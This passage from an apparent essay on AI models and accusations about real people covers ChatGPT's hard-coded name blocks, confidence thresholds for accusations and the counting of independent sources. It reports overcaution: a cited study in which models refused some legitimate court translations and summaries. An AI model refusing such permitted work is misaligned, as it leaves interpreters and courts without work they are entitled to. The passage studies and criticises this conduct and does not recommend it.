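In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not process certain names. 404 Media found that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a conversation produced an error message and ended the chat. Willison (2024) also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a fixed filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user. Hood's name was probably the first that OpenAI blocked, in 2023, according to the same report.

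Several of these people had complained about false statements. Hood had threatened to sue, and Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT defamed him. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford University, is quoted in the Deccan Herald as saying that legal risk might have been a consideration. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats.

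A block of this kind is very effective against one false accusation in one product, and it doesn't depend on calibration. But it also blocks every true statement about the person and affects everyone with the same name. A man called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to improve a CV with his name on it. The filter left the model unchanged, and Willison notes that it applied only to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, so other companies' products that used the same models could still have repeated the accusation. It protects only people who know about the error and can get OpenAI's attention, which excludes most private individuals. Microsoft's fixed reply about Bernklau was better in one respect, because it told users that the accusation was false.

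### Too many refusals and silence about real wrongdoing

A model that is too cautious about crime can hinder legitimate work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translating and summarising text for criminal courts. The models refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries because of the content or for ethical reasons. A rule against accusations could easily add to these refusals, although they were not caused by uncertainty about a person.

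Developers can avoid some of these refusals by applying the threshold only to accusations that a model makes itself. If a court interpreter gives a model a witness statement to translate, a faithful translation adds no claim of the model's own. Under a similar exception in OpenAI's rules, a model should translate or summarise sensitive text that the user has provided.

A more serious objection is that the model would stay silent about true wrongdoing. Take 100 accusations that each have a 95% chance of being true. A model with a threshold of 0.99 would withhold all of them, including about 95 true ones, to avoid about five false ones. If a false accusation is 99 times as harmful as a true one is useful, this is the right choice, because five false accusations would do as much harm as 495 true ones would do good. If it is only nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.9 and the model should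 state all 100.

A confidence threshold would be least likely to suppress true accusations against prominent people, because a minister's conviction usually leaves court records and plenty of independent reporting. It would be more likely to suppress one against a local landlord who cheated tenants and whose case appeared in one newspaper. The threshold would also delay accusations against powerful people until the evidence was strong, which could be too late for voters. A model can avoid some of this by attributing the claim, as in "the newspaper reported that prosecutors have charged her", which can be almost certainly true while her guilt is still in doubt. Blocking a name prevents attributed claims too, so a corrupt official who got his name blocked would also stop the model from mentioning accurate reports about him.

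A system that abstains also shouldn't imply that the person is innocent. If a landlord asks about an applicant and the system replies that the applicant has no criminal record, it probably can't support that claim. It should give an "I don't know" answer, ideally worded the same way whether or not it has found an unconfirmed accusation, so that users can't treat the refusal as a hint.

### When the retrieved sources have the same skew

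The last objection is that a search returns documents from the same skewed record that the model learned from. One danger is that publishers often copy crime stories from news agencies, so a system that counted pages instead of independent sources would make accusations far too readily. Suppose the odds that a woman has committed fraud are 1 to 1,000 before the system reads anything, and that a report accusing her is 1,000 times as likely to exist if she did it. One report raises the odds to even, a probability of 50%. A second, independent report would raise them to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%, which passes the threshold. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability is still 50%.

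Missing outcomes are harder to deal with, because the system may find only accurate pages. In the earlier example of a newspaper that rarely follows up its arrest stories, 48% of the people with no follow-up had been convicted. A calibrated system wouldn't state that any of them was convicted. It could still state that police had arrested them, since this is almost certain. Anyone asking about the plumber would then learn only of the arrest.

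A better rule would require the system to search separately for the outcome of the case, give the date of the arrest, and say so if it finds no outcome. For a private person with an old arrest for a minor offence, the system could leave the arrest out, as some newspapers now do. Calibration can't settle that choice, because it concerns whether a statement is true, not whether readers will draw a false conclusion from it.
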